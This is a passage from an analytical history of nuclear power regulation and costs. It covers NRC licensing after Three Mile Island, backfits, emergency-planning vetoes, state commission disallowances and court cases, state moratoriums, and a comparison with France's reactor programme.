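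It is uncertain how much contested cases slowed the licensing of other plants. Cohen found little relation between the number of contested cases in a year and how long licensing took for the other plants, and the slowest years were also those when the AEC had the most work. The Hartsville plant took 32 months to license even though it had no private opponents. Federal auditors thought about seven of those months were unnecessary. The 1976 halt accounted for about three, but the NRC also took 33 days to get a short notice printed and more than a year to set up the hearing.

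Cohen's model also covers only the time until the construction permit. It leaves out what stricter standards cost a utility whose plant was half built, which could be much more than the cost of a longer hearing.

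## The licensing pause and new rules after Three Mile Island, 1979–1985

The accident of 28 March 1979 began with a minor fault in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then failed to close, and cooling water drained out through it for more than two hours. The operators did not realise this because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. No instrument showed how much water covered the core, and a gauge elsewhere in the cooling system suggested that there was too much. The operators therefore cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. Federal experts expected it to cause less than one death from cancer among everyone living within fifty miles, according to *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history sponsored by the NRC.

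The accident exposed failures at the NRC. A similar sequence of events had begun in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where an operator stopped the leak in time. Neither the NRC nor the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, had effectively warned other owners. During the crisis, the agency's experts feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, although it contained no free oxygen, which hydrogen needs to burn. The NRC, the utility and the state had also failed to prepare properly for an evacuation.

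### The pause

After the accident, the NRC issued no operating licences while its staff worked on the causes, though no statute or court order required it to stop. In November 1979 the commissioners formalised the pause by suspending the rule that let a licensing board's approval take effect immediately, so every new permit or licence needed their own decision. President Carter endorsed the pause on 7 December, noted that the NRC could still license plants case by case, and urged it to finish within six months. This was a declared pause with a stated purpose and a hoped-for end, rather than a de facto moratorium.

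The presidential commission that investigated the accident came one vote short of recommending a halt to new construction permits until the President and Congress had considered its findings. Six of the twelve members voted for the halt, four voted against and two abstained, according to the chairman, John Kemeny, in the commission's *Supplemental Views* (1979).

Sequoyah 1 in Tennessee, North Anna 2 in Virginia and Salem 2 in New Jersey were among the reactors that waited. On 29 February 1980 Sequoyah 1 received the first low-power licence after the accident, which let its owner load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5 per cent of its output. North Anna 2 got the first full-power licence that August and Sequoyah 1 the second in September. The NRC's list of full-power licences has no entry for 1979. Salem 2 waited until May 1981. The pause therefore lasted eleven months to the first low-power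 licence and almost seventeen to the first full-power licence.

The NRC's forecasts give a rough idea of how many plants the pause held up. In November 1978 the agency expected to issue 14 operating licences in the two fiscal years to September 1980. It had lowered that forecast to nine by June 1979 and to three by April 1980. The pause did not cause all of that drop, since reactors had been behind schedule for years and some of the 14 would probably have missed their dates anyway.

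Construction permitting effectively never resumed. At the end of August 1979 the NRC had 25 reactors under review for a permit, and in April 1980 it expected to complete none of these reviews before October 1981. It settled the safety requirements for the remaining applicants only in early 1982, and those applicants cancelled all their projects. In this case the regulator did stop issuing construction permits for a time, but utilities had planned these reactors during the boom and now had other reasons to drop them.

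Nearly finished plants kept waiting after the pause had ended, because the NRC had moved much of its staff from licensing to safety reviews. By 1981 about 11 plants were nearly complete but had no licence, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Regulatory Reform Arrives at the NRC* (1981), and a delay could cost as much as half a million dollars a day, or about $180 million a year. This was a change from the 1970s. Bradford (2009), in testimony to the Senate hearing *Three Mile Island*, said that contested hearings had not delayed plants before the accident, because they took place before or during construction. (Peter Bradford was one of the NRC's commissioners in 1979.)

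The NRC and Congress responded by trying to shorten the hearings. In May 1981 the NRC stopped making new licences wait for its appeal board, and it proposed to limit each intervenor to 50 written questions. Environmental Law Reporter blamed the NRC's staff for most of the delay and compared these reforms to looking for a lost coin under a street lamp because the light is there.

### From recommendations to requirements

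Kemeny's commission reported on 30 October 1979. It thought the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. It blamed shallow operator training, confusing control rooms, and companies and regulators that had not acted on safety information. It also concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety. Mitchell Rogovin, a lawyer hired by the NRC to lead its own inquiry, reached similar conclusions in January 1980 and said the agency was "not so much badly managed as it is not managed at all".

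Both inquiries recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter instead kept the commission and gave its chairman more power, but the White House staff endorsed 38 of Kemeny's 44 recommendations.

In May 1980 the NRC combined these recommendations with those of its own task forces in an action plan, NUREG-0660, which ranged from urgent changes at existing plants to long-term research. In November it issued NUREG-0737, which listed the items it had approved for plants, with technical details and deadlines. NUREG reports lack the force of regulations, so the NRC made the items binding through orders to operating plants and conditions in new licences.

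### A new requirement at a half-built plant

Some of the changes, such as training operators better or putting an extra engineer on each shift, were easy to make at any stage. Changes to equipment and buildings were harder.

In the control room, for example, owners had to install a direct indication of whether the relief valves were open and instruments to warn operators if the core was losing its cooling. They also had to review the room's layout for anything that might confuse people. If a plant was still on the drawing board, this meant adding a few sensors and rearranging some panels. At a half-built plant, electricians might already have wired the panels and laid the cables, and a new sensor near the reactor needed a cable route through the sealed wall of the containment building. Measuring the water level inside the reactor was harder still, because manufacturers had not designed most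 of the pressure vessels for such an instrument.

Owners also had to check whether workers could still reach essential equipment after an accident that filled the pipes with highly radioactive water. If they could not, the plant needed thicker shielding or a different pipe route. An engineer can quickly thicken a wall in a design, but in a finished building the floor may not carry the extra weight, and pipes and cable trays are in the way. Moving them means repeating the calculations that show their supports would survive an earthquake.

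The delay often costs more than the work. Suppose that a change would cost $20 million if the utility made it before construction. At a plant on which the utility has already spent $1.5 billion, at 12 per cent interest, workers first remove $10 million worth of finished work, and the opening slips by three months:

extra cost = new work + removal + money already spent × interest rate × delay

= $20 million + $10 million + ($1.5 billion × 0.12 × 0.25) = $75 million

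Interest makes up $45 million of this and would not appear in the plant's overnight cost. The wages of engineers and crews who have to wait during those three months are extra, and they do count towards the overnight cost, even when those workers build nothing.

Uncertainty about the new requirements added to the expense. Between the accident and the end of 1980, builders did not know exactly what the final list would contain, and the NRC was still revising parts of it in 1982. Builders could continue and risk having to tear out the work, or wait and pay interest during the delay.

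Backfits, or changes to finished or half-built plants, were already happening before 1979. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites the energy analyst Charles Komanoff's count of the regulator's guides to acceptable design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. After the accident, the regulator added many requirements at once to a process that was already raising costs.

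### Plants finished before and after the accident

The most quoted estimate of the effect comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Pielke reports its finding that American reactors under construction at the time of the accident and later opened had median overnight costs 2.8 times those of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. These reactors made up about a third of the American fleet, according to *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, a Breakthrough Institute article by one of the study's authors. The costs are in constant dollars, so general inflation does not explain the difference.

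Pielke goes too far in concluding that, since overnight cost leaves out interest, the higher cost reflects physical rework and redesign. Overnight cost also covers idle crews, poor management and larger engineering staffs. Pielke himself cites a finding by Eash-Gates and colleagues that indirect costs such as engineering and supervision caused 72 per cent of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. New rules certainly caused some of those indirect costs, but badly run projects incur them too.

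The comparison also cannot separate the accident's effects from trends that began before it. Costs had been rising steeply since the 1960s, so later plants would have cost more than earlier ones even without Three Mile Island. Many of the reactors under construction in 1979 were well behind schedule before the accident, and the Congressional Budget Office had attributed nearly half of such delay to lower demand forecasts and financing problems.

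Sorting plants by whether they opened before or after the accident also biases the comparison, because badly run projects are more likely to fall in the later group. Of two reactors started in 1972, for example, one with a competent builder might have opened in 1978 and one with a poor builder in 1982. The later group would therefore look slower and more expensive even if the NRC had changed nothing. Cancellations have the opposite effect, because utilities probably abandoned some of the worst projects, whose costs never entered the comparison.

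Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticise the study for leaving out interest, so the ratio of 2.8 may understate the increase in the utilities' full bill. But the ratio probably overstates what the new rules cost, because it also includes the effect of everything else that went wrong at these plants.

### A veto through emergency planning

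The NRC's new emergency-planning rule required little construction, but it made utilities dependent on governments that had no say over the reactor. In 1979 the agency adopted two planning zones around each plant. Officials had to prepare to protect people from direct exposure to radiation within about ten miles, and from contaminated food within about fifty miles. In August 1980 the NRC ruled that it would not approve a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan.

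Federal law leaves the radiation safety of reactors to the NRC, so a county that thought a reactor dangerous could not refuse it a licence, but it could decline to help write an evacuation plan. According to Walker, the industry and many members of Congress warned that the NRC's emergency planning rule would give states and localities an effective veto. In July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly rejected letting the NRC supply a plan where a state refused to cooperate, on the grounds that this would intrude on the states. The NRC acknowledged that local governments could use its rule to block a reactor, but expected them to act as partners.

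Like any other delay, a local government's refusal to take part in emergency planning did the most harm when a plant was nearly finished. The utility could not move the reactor to a county with more cooperative officials or better evacuation routes. A 1980 law allowed the NRC to consider a utility's own emergency plan instead, but a utility has no power to close roads or direct traffic. Suffolk County, New York, refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant, which its owner finished but eventually abandoned.

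Massachusetts tried the same at Seabrook, just across the state line in New Hampshire. In 1986, when the first reactor was complete, the Massachusetts governor declined to submit emergency plans for the state's towns within ten miles of the plant. The NRC changed its rule the next year so that it could assess a utility's plan on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency. Seabrook received its full-power licence in 1990. The veto was weaker than it first looked, because the NRC could change the rule that had created it, but using it could still cost an owner years of interest.

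### The backfit rule of 1985

Since 1970, NRC rules had required a backfit to provide substantial additional protection. In practice, the agency's staff often bypassed this test by sending utilities new guidance or new interpretations of old rules. A stricter version took effect in October 1985. Before imposing a backfit, the NRC now had to analyse it and show that it would substantially increase the protection of the public and that this increase justified the direct and indirect costs. The new rule also treated new staff interpretations as backfits.

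The test did not apply to changes a plant needed to comply with existing rules or to be adequately safe. The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in 1987 because its wording could have let the NRC consider costs even when deciding what adequate safety required. The NRC reissued it in 1988 without that ambiguity.

The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC the power to order design changes to plants under construction, and the 1985 backfit rule limits that power. Pielke describes the rule as the source of the power and proposes a legal threshold for such changes. Since the rule already limits them, the main difference would be that the NRC could not rewrite a threshold set by statute.

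The rule came too late for the reactors ordered during the boom. It did not cancel the requirements imposed after the accident, and most of the plants that utilities would ever finish were already running or close to it. It protected future reactors most, because any new requirement imposed after they received a construction permit would count as a backfit. For projects with older permits, the protection began only six months before the NRC accepted the application for an operating licence, often years after construction had started. No utility applied for a construction permit in the years that followed, so nobody found out whether the rule would have controlled the cost of a new reactor.

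## State commissions and the costs left with shareholders, 1976–1990

By the early 1980s, utilities were finishing reactors that cost several times their original budgets, and state commissions had to decide who would pay. Commissions had usually let a utility add the full cost of a new plant to its rate base, but they now began to leave part of that cost with shareholders. A utility could therefore build a reactor that met every federal safety requirement and still lose more than a billion dollars on it.

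### How a commission set rates

A utility that wanted higher prices filed a rate case with its state commission. The commission's staff, industrial customers and often a public advocate for consumers could dispute the company's figures at a hearing. The commission then decided how much revenue the utility could collect in a year:

allowed revenue = running costs + taxes + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base)

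Depreciation repays the investors' money over the plant's life. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) arose from a rate case of this kind. In January 1983 Pennsylvania's commission allowed Duquesne Light, which served Pittsburgh, to earn 11.64 per cent on a rate base of nearly $1.8 billion, or about $200 million, roughly a quarter of the company's revenue. The percentage was an average across the returns to different investors. The company's debt cost it 9.42 per cent, and the commission allowed 16.14 per cent on its common shares.

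A reactor normally entered the rate base only when it began to serve customers, though some states let utilities charge for it earlier. The commission therefore judged the cost after the utility had spent the money.

### Prudence reviews, usefulness and phase-ins

In a prudence review, a commission asks whether the utility's managers acted reasonably, given what they knew at the time. Burns argues in *Prudent Investment Test*, a study written for state commissions in the 1980s, that only decisions, not plants or cost overruns, can be prudent or imprudent. A commission that wants to disallow part of an overrun therefore has to identify an imprudent decision, such as keeping an incompetent contractor, and estimate what the plant would have cost without it. The test goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who proposed in 1923 that utilities should earn a return on all the money they had prudently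 invested, even if an investment later turned out badly.

The other test is whether the plant is "used and useful", meaning that it serves customers. A plant can fail this test even if nobody made a mistake. A cancelled reactor fails, and a finished one may fail in part if the utility has more capacity than its customers need. Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a reactor and the commission traces $400 million of this to bad management. A prudence review would leave $2.6 billion in the rate base. If demand has stagnated and customers need only half of the plant, a strict commission could exclude another $1.3 billion.

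Baumol and Sidak point out in *The Pig in the Python Revisited* that when a commission disallows an investment, the utility's shareholders lose both the return *of* their capital, through depreciation, and the return *on* it. They add that such disallowances became more common as groups organised against new nuclear plants.

A phase-in of higher rates also keeps bills down at first, but customers pay the difference later, with interest. Suppose a new reactor adds $400 million a year to what customers owe. The commission lets the utility collect $100 million in the first year, $200 million in the second, $300 million in the third and the full amount from then on. By the end of the third year, the utility has deferred $600 million of revenue, and with interest at 10 per cent, customers owe it $683 million. The utility is short of cash for a few years, but shareholders lose nothing if the commission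 keeps its promise to let the utility collect that debt.

### The commissions' case for disallowances

State commissions disallowed well over $10 billion of spending on power plants in the 1980s, most of it on reactors. One of the largest cases was Nine Mile Point 2 in New York, which cost more than $6 billion. The state commission let the plant's five owners recover about $4.2 billion, leaving shareholders to bear about $2 billion. In California, the commission's staff recommended disallowing $4.4 billion of the roughly $5.5 billion cost of Diablo Canyon. The case ended in 1988 with a settlement that paid the owner for each kilowatt-hour the plant produced, so shareholders would lose money if the plant ran badly.

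The commissions argued that customers should not pay for mismanagement. Households cannot switch suppliers when a local monopoly wastes money, so the commission has to impose the discipline that competitors impose in other markets. If a utility could recover all its spending, however wasteful, its managers would have little reason to dismiss a bad contractor or abandon a hopeless project. The argument is strong for prudence reviews, especially since several utilities had built reactors on budget under the same federal rules.

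The case for leaving costs with shareholders is weaker under the "used and useful" test, because they can lose money on a decision that everyone considered sensible at the time. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Duquesne* offers the better justification that an ordinary company also loses money when it builds a factory nobody needs. But an ordinary company can make large profits when it guesses right, while a utility whose reactor turned out to be a bargain would still have earned only its allowed return.

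### Shoreham, Seabrook and the Washington default

Three projects showed investors how much they could lose.

When the Long Island Lighting Company announced its Shoreham plant in the 1960s, it expected to pay about $70 million. The finished reactor cost about $5.5 billion, or about $6,700 per kilowatt. In 1985 New York's commission found that the company had spent $1.4 billion of this imprudently. Shoreham ran only in low-power tests because Suffolk County refused to take part in emergency planning. In February 1989 the company agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar in return for a series of rate increases. The NRC granted a full-power licence two months later, but the company never used it. Shareholders lost a very large sum, but customers paid for most of the plant even though it never operated commercially.

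Seabrook's lead owner, the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, held about 36 per cent of the project. It had expected two reactors to cost less than $1 billion, but the partners cancelled one, and the other cost more than $6 billion. A 1979 New Hampshire law barred the company from charging customers for a plant before it operated. The reactor was complete in 1986, but the dispute over evacuation plans kept it from opening, and the company had to keep paying interest on about $2 billion without any income from the plant. The state's supreme court upheld the law on 26 January 1988. Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, the first large investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression. In the rescue that followed, another utility took the company over and the state accepted seven annual rate increases of 5.5 per cent, which compound to 45 per cent.

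The bankruptcy shows how separate rules can combine. The NRC's emergency-planning rule let Massachusetts delay the reactor, and New Hampshire's law made the delay ruinous, although neither rule prohibited building a reactor.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of publicly owned utilities in the Pacific Northwest, had no shareholders and did not answer to a state commission in the same way. It set out to build five reactors at once. The estimated cost rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion while forecasts of demand fell, and in January 1982 the consortium cancelled two reactors. Eighty-eight utilities had promised to pay for those two whether or not they ever ran. In June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the authority to make that promise. The consortium defaulted that summer on $2.25 billion of bonds, the largest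 municipal default in American history at the time. It finished only one of its five reactors.

Lenders had therefore lost money on reactors even where no commission had disallowed any costs, so tougher commissions cannot fully explain why nuclear projects frightened investors in the 1980s.

### *Duquesne Light v. Barasch*

Utilities hoped the Constitution would protect them, since it forbids the government to take private property without fair payment. The Supreme Court considered this argument in a case about four reactors that were never built.

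In 1967, Duquesne Light and a smaller company, Pennsylvania Power, joined three other utilities in a venture to build seven large reactors. The partners cancelled four in 1980, after the oil embargo and Three Mile Island had changed the outlook. Duquesne had spent $34.7 million on the four, and Pennsylvania Power $9.6 million. The state commission investigated and concluded that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, including when they cancelled. It let them recover the money from customers over ten years, but without a return on it.

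This was already a compromise that would have left shareholders with about $15 million of Duquesne's loss. The ten annual payments of $3.5 million added up to the full $35 million, but discounted at the company's overall return of 11.64 per cent, they were worth only about $20 million when they began.

In December 1982, about a month before the commission issued its order, Pennsylvania passed a law that kept a plant's cost out of customers' rates until the plant was used and useful. The commission thought the ten-year recovery was still legal, but the state's consumer advocate appealed and the Pennsylvania supreme court ruled that it was not. The ruling left the two companies unable to recover anything, although the commission had found no fault with them.

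The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in January 1989 by eight votes to one, and the one dissenter objected only that the case was not yet ready for review. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion follows a 1944 precedent, under which the Constitution protects a utility from unreasonably low rates overall but does not prescribe a method for setting them. A state could therefore refuse to let a utility charge customers for a prudent investment, as long as its overall rates were not unreasonably low. Duquesne did not argue that its rates as a whole were too low, and the lost payments came to 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue.

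The ruling gave states only limited freedom to leave costs with shareholders, because the sums at issue were so small. The justices did not decide what would happen if a state refused to let a utility charge customers for a reactor that made up half of its assets. Rehnquist warned that a state would raise "serious constitutional questions" if it arbitrarily switched between rate-setting methods in a way that made investors bear the losses on bad plants but denied them the gains on good ones. Antonin Scalia, joined by two other justices, added that courts might have to count all prudent investment when they judge whether a utility's overall return is fair.

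The national association of state commissions had urged the Court to uphold the law. Pennsylvania had already softened it, and since 1985 its commission could again let utilities recover what they had prudently spent on cancelled plants, but the change came too late for Duquesne.

### What the risk of a disallowance does to an investment

In a footnote, Rehnquist acknowledged that Pennsylvania's system was slightly riskier for investors than a pure prudence test, and presumed that the commission raised the allowed return to compensate. Whether commissions did so matters greatly to anyone deciding whether to build.

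Suppose that a utility may earn exactly its cost of capital, the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. It is considering a $1 billion reactor and sees a 20 per cent chance that the commission will disallow 30 per cent of the cost. Its expected loss is

0.20 × 0.30 × $1 billion = $60 million

or 6 per cent of its capital, before construction begins. There is no matching chance of a gain, since the best possible outcome is that the utility earns what its investors could have earned anyway. A utility that expects this should not build, even if the reactor would be good for its customers.

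A higher allowed return can close the gap. If the cost of capital is 10 per cent and customers repay the plant's cost in equal parts over 30 years, the commission would have to allow about 10.9 per cent on the part of the cost it accepts. The increase is small, but the commission has to promise it in advance and keep allowing it for three decades, including at plants where nothing went wrong. The economists Kolbe and Tye argued in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* in 1991 that a return equal to the cost of capital falls short whenever a disallowance is possible. The usual estimates of that cost measure what investors expect to earn, so a commission that allows only this much leaves out the extra needed to cover expected disallowances. The federal appeals judge Cudahy called their article insightful in *Shedding Light on Duquesne* (1991).

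*Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior* (Lyon and Mayo, 2005) tested a version of the theory's prediction that utilities would invest less after seeing a commission disallow large sums. It examined whether the disallowances of the 1980s were opportunism, in which a commission lets a utility build and then disallows the cost once the money is spent. Opportunism should have made every utility under that commission more cautious, because any of them could be next, whereas punishing only bad managers would have given well-run utilities in the same state no reason to change their plans. Lyon and Mayo therefore compared how much utilities invested under each commission, including those that had suffered no disallowance. Overall, they found little evidence of opportunism.

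This supports the commissions' defence, but it is weaker evidence about reactors. Utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the big disallowances began, so disallowances could at most keep orders from recovering. A utility could also keep investing in power lines and small gas plants, whose costs it could predict, while avoiding reactors, which had led to the largest losses.

### California's conditions on new plants

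Some states went further and stopped new reactors by law. In 1976 California barred its energy commission from certifying a new nuclear plant until the commission found that the federal government had approved a proven method for permanently disposing of highly radioactive waste. The legislature could overrule that finding. Each new plant also had to have enough temporary storage for its spent fuel.

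Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued, arguing that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety. They had a lot to lose by waiting, because planning and building a reactor took 12 to 14 years and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million on one project before notifying the state that it would apply.

The Supreme Court ruled for California in 1983, in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. Justice Byron White, who wrote the main opinion, agreed with the utilities that states may not regulate nuclear safety, and rejected California's broader argument that a state may halt construction until its safety concerns are met. But Congress had left states their traditional power to decide whether they needed a power plant, what kind it should be and what it might cost. California's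 law was therefore valid if the state had passed it for economic reasons.

California said that it had passed its law for economic reasons. If utilities could not dispose of their spent fuel, storage pools would fill up and reactors might have to shut down, which made them an unreliable investment. In 1976 a committee of the state assembly had described the waste problem as "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The utilities replied that the law had grown out of a ballot initiative plainly concerned with safety, and that another state agency could already reject uneconomic plants one by one. Justice White declined to look for the legislature's true motive and accepted the stated one. He concluded that Congress had left states enough authority for nuclear power "to be slowed or even stopped for economic reasons", and that only Congress could change that.

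A state that feared radiation could therefore get the result it wanted as long as it gave a believable economic reason. The decision is the clearest legal approval of indirectly slowing nuclear power in the United States. *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the unanimous ruling surprised many observers.

The law probably prevented some projects. A federal trial court had found that the two utilities would revive their plans for reactors if the 1976 conditions and certain other provisions were no longer in force. But California's halt was a formal prohibition with a condition attached, so it was not a de facto moratorium. Similar laws also cannot explain the nationwide halt in reactor orders. Sixteen states have had some kind of restriction since the 1970s, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *What Is a Nuclear Moratorium?* (2024), but utilities in the other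 34 did not order reactors either.

### The state laws today

The restrictions vary by state. Minnesota prohibits new reactors outright, Massachusetts requires a statewide vote among other conditions, and Rhode Island and Vermont require the legislature's approval. New York restricts new reactors only in the Long Island Lighting Company's former service area. Several states copied California's requirement that new plants wait for a permanent waste site, which the federal government still has not opened. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* (2026) names the lack of such a site as a main reason for the restrictions, along with safety, cost overruns and public opposition.

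New Jersey's de facto moratorium was almost accidental in its later years. A coastal development law required an NRC-approved method of waste disposal, but the requirement was so outdated that no applicant could meet it. The state changed the law in April 2026, and its environment department can now approve a plant that stores its waste in line with NRC rules (Nuclear News, *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium*, 2026).

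The Nuclear Energy Institute's industry guide, *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, lists six states that have fully repealed their restrictions: Wisconsin (2016), Kentucky (2017), Montana (2021), West Virginia (2022), and Illinois and New Jersey (both 2026). The 2026 repeals left eight states on the Energy Department's list with statewide restrictions, plus narrower ones in New York and Connecticut. Legislators have cited rising electricity demand, climate goals and jobs as reasons for repeal.

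Some states have kept their restrictions on nuclear power or may add new ones. A study for Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its moratorium (Kaufman, 2026, *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power*). New York's governor wants five gigawatts of nuclear power, but the chair of the state senate's energy committee said in April 2026 that he would propose a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects (Bloomberg Government, *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*). California's 1976 law was still in force in September 2026. The legislature had passed a bill that August to study lifting part of the ban, and lawmakers now worried less about spent fuel than about reaching the state's 2045 clean-energy target (Penn, 2026, *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*).

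## Why France kept building reactors, 1974–1999

France kept ordering reactors for more than a decade after American utilities stopped. Électricité de France (EDF), the state electricity company, gave up French gas-cooled designs around 1970 and built its next plants under licence from the American manufacturer Westinghouse. Because both countries were building much the same kind of reactor, the technology alone cannot explain why American utilities stopped ordering them.

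### The Messmer plan

In 1973 France met 70 per cent of its energy needs with imported oil, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025), a magazine history of the programme. Unlike Britain and West Germany, France did not have abundant coal to fall back on. After the Arab embargo drove up the price of oil, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a crash programme of reactors in March 1974.

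Accounts differ on how many reactors France planned to build. Energy Transition's *French nuclear power history* (2015) gives the target as 44 plants under construction by 1980 and rejects the often repeated figure of 13. That figure may come from the programme's first instalment, since Grubler's *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (2009) describes a plan to order about 13,000 megawatts within two years. Projections for 2000 ran to 100 reactors or more.

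The government adopted the plan without a parliamentary vote. A commission of officials, EDF managers and nuclear engineers had favoured a large programme even before the oil shock. The National Assembly first debated the programme in May 1975, and only perfunctorily, according to a study quoted in Delmas and Heiman's *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (2001).

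EDF eventually completed 58 of the new reactors, including six that it had ordered before the plan. Grubler lists them by series:

| Series | Reactors | Megawatts each | Built | Average construction time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CP0 | 6 | 900 | 1971–1979 | 63 months |
| CP1 | 18 | 900 | 1974–1985 | 65 months |
| CP2 | 10 | 900 | 1976–1987 | 67 months |
| P4 | 8 | 1,300 | 1977–1986 | 78 months |
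| P'4 | 12 | 1,300 | 1979–1993 | 90 months |
| N4 | 4 | 1,500 | 1984–1999 | 126 months |

Three-quarters of this capacity joined the grid between 1980 and 1990. By 2000 the reactors produced close to 80 per cent of French electricity.

### One buyer and a few standard designs

Fifty-three American utilities had taken part in reactor projects by 1982. They bought from four manufacturers and hired about a dozen engineering firms, so almost every plant was different. In France, EDF was the only buyer, and from 1975 Framatome was the only manufacturer. EDF employed thousands of engineers and managed construction itself.

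EDF ordered reactors in batches and kept the design fixed within each batch. Marcel Boiteux, who ran the company for much of this period, recalled telling engineers who had a clever improvement that "this will be for the next series, but right now, we change nothing". An American utility could not promise its builders a fixed design, because the regulator might require a change at any time. French reactors took 76 months to build on average, against 108 months in an American sample that Grubler uses for comparison.

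EDF could also keep borrowing when American utilities could not, because it had state backing and got favourable terms. Its debt passed 100 billion francs around 1980, when it was close to twice the company's annual revenue, and reached about 230 billion by the end of the decade. American utilities were losing their bond ratings in the same years and had to persuade private investors to buy their shares. EDF had no private shareholders, and France had no equivalent of the American state commissions, which could make a utility's shareholders pay for an expensive reactor.

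### Regulators, courts and local councils

French safety officials worked out their standards in private with EDF and the Commissariat à l'Énergie Atomique (CEA), the state nuclear research agency. Foreign observers called this "French cooking". The regulators belonged to the industry ministry or answered to the CEA, and Grubler found no documented case between 1970 and 1999 in which they acted against the government, EDF or the CEA. Opponents had no equivalent of the American licensing hearing. This arrangement made the rules predictable but left few outsiders able to check whether they were strict enough.

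Delmas and Heiman explain the difference with a model in which policies lie on a line from pro-nuclear to anti-nuclear. In the United States, the regulator chooses a policy, Congress moves that policy into the range members will tolerate, and the courts can then move it within that range. During the 1970s public opinion pushed the range towards the anti-nuclear end. Divisions in Congress also widened the range, which gave judges more room to move policy. In France the president and the ministries set the range, party discipline keeps parliament inside it, and the courts have no effective say. A similar change in public opinion therefore had little effect on French policy.

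Economists often expect divided powers and independent courts to make a government's promises to investors more reliable, since no single politician can break them. Delmas and Heiman think this was true of American nuclear power until opponents organised, and that the same institutions then let those opponents influence decisions.

The model describes the two systems well, but its account of the American decline is less convincing. Delmas and Heiman date the decline from about 1971, the year of the Calvert Cliffs ruling, yet American utilities ordered 108 reactors from 1972 to 1974. The Congressional Budget Office found that regulators, courts and referendums together caused only about a fifth of the delay at plants under construction. French builders probably gained more from stable designs and easy credit than from weak courts.

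Local councils had strong reasons to want a reactor. French business taxes went largely to the area where a plant stood, and residents of Avoine, next to the Chinon plant, paid a local housing tax of 0.1 per cent when the regional average was 12 per cent. Mayors could build schools and sports halls without raising taxes, and some lobbied for more reactors. French councils lacked the kind of power that Suffolk County used against the Shoreham plant.

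Flamanville, in Normandy, and Golfech, in the south-west, held local votes on nuclear plants in 1975. At Flamanville, the prefect, who represents the central government, would not let the mayor call the vote a "referendum", according to a newspaper report, *Plea for Moratorium* (1975). Supporters of the plant promised lower taxes and free electricity, and won. Golfech voted overwhelmingly against its plant. EDF kept negotiating, and in 1982 it agreed to pay the region 10 million francs a year during construction, which began that year, and 6 million a year afterwards.

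### Creys-Malville and Plogoff

Support for nuclear power in France fell from 74 per cent in 1974 to 47 per cent in 1978. In the summer of 1977 many thousands of people marched on Creys-Malville, east of Lyon, where Superphénix was being built. Superphénix was a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it consumes. One person died and about 100 were hurt in clashes with police, but construction continued.

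Superphénix was built despite the protests of 1977, and it later failed largely because it was unreliable. A sodium leak in 1987 led to long closures, and in 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin, whose coalition included the Greens, announced that the government would abandon the reactor.

Opponents won much sooner at Plogoff, on the western tip of Brittany, where EDF planned a conventional nuclear plant. Residents clashed with riot police for weeks during the official inquiry in early 1980. François Mitterrand, the Socialist candidate for president, promised to drop the project, and his government cancelled it after he won the 1981 election.

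Mitterrand had also proposed to halt all new orders until after a national debate and referendum. In office he settled for a two-day debate in parliament, and his government cut the orders planned for 1982 and 1983 from nine reactors to six. Plogoff's opponents had won through a presidential election rather than through a court or a licensing board. Concentrated power protected the programme from local opponents, but also meant that a new president could have stopped it.

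### How much French costs rose

EDF guarded its construction costs closely, so outsiders could only guess at them until the government published figures for the whole programme in 2000. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) uses these figures to estimate how the cost of a reactor changed. They gave EDF's total spending each year but not the cost of each plant. Grubler therefore estimated how much capacity EDF had, in effect, built each year from the dates each reactor was under construction, assuming that spending on it rose to a peak and then fell. If EDF spent 30 billion francs in a year on work equivalent to 5,000 megawatts, for example, the average cost was 6,000 francs per kilowatt.

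By this method, the early reactors cost about 4,200 francs per kilowatt at 1998 prices and the last four about 14,500, roughly 3.5 times as much. Costs rose this much in a country with a single builder, standard designs and a friendly regulator.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, published construction costs for each pair of reactors. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2015), in *Revisiting the Costs Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power*, used these accounts and found that costs had risen only 1.5 times between the first and the last unit. The American increase, by their count, was sevenfold. An earlier version of the article, *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2012), lists the audited costs, which can be averaged by series and set beside the estimates in Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (2012):

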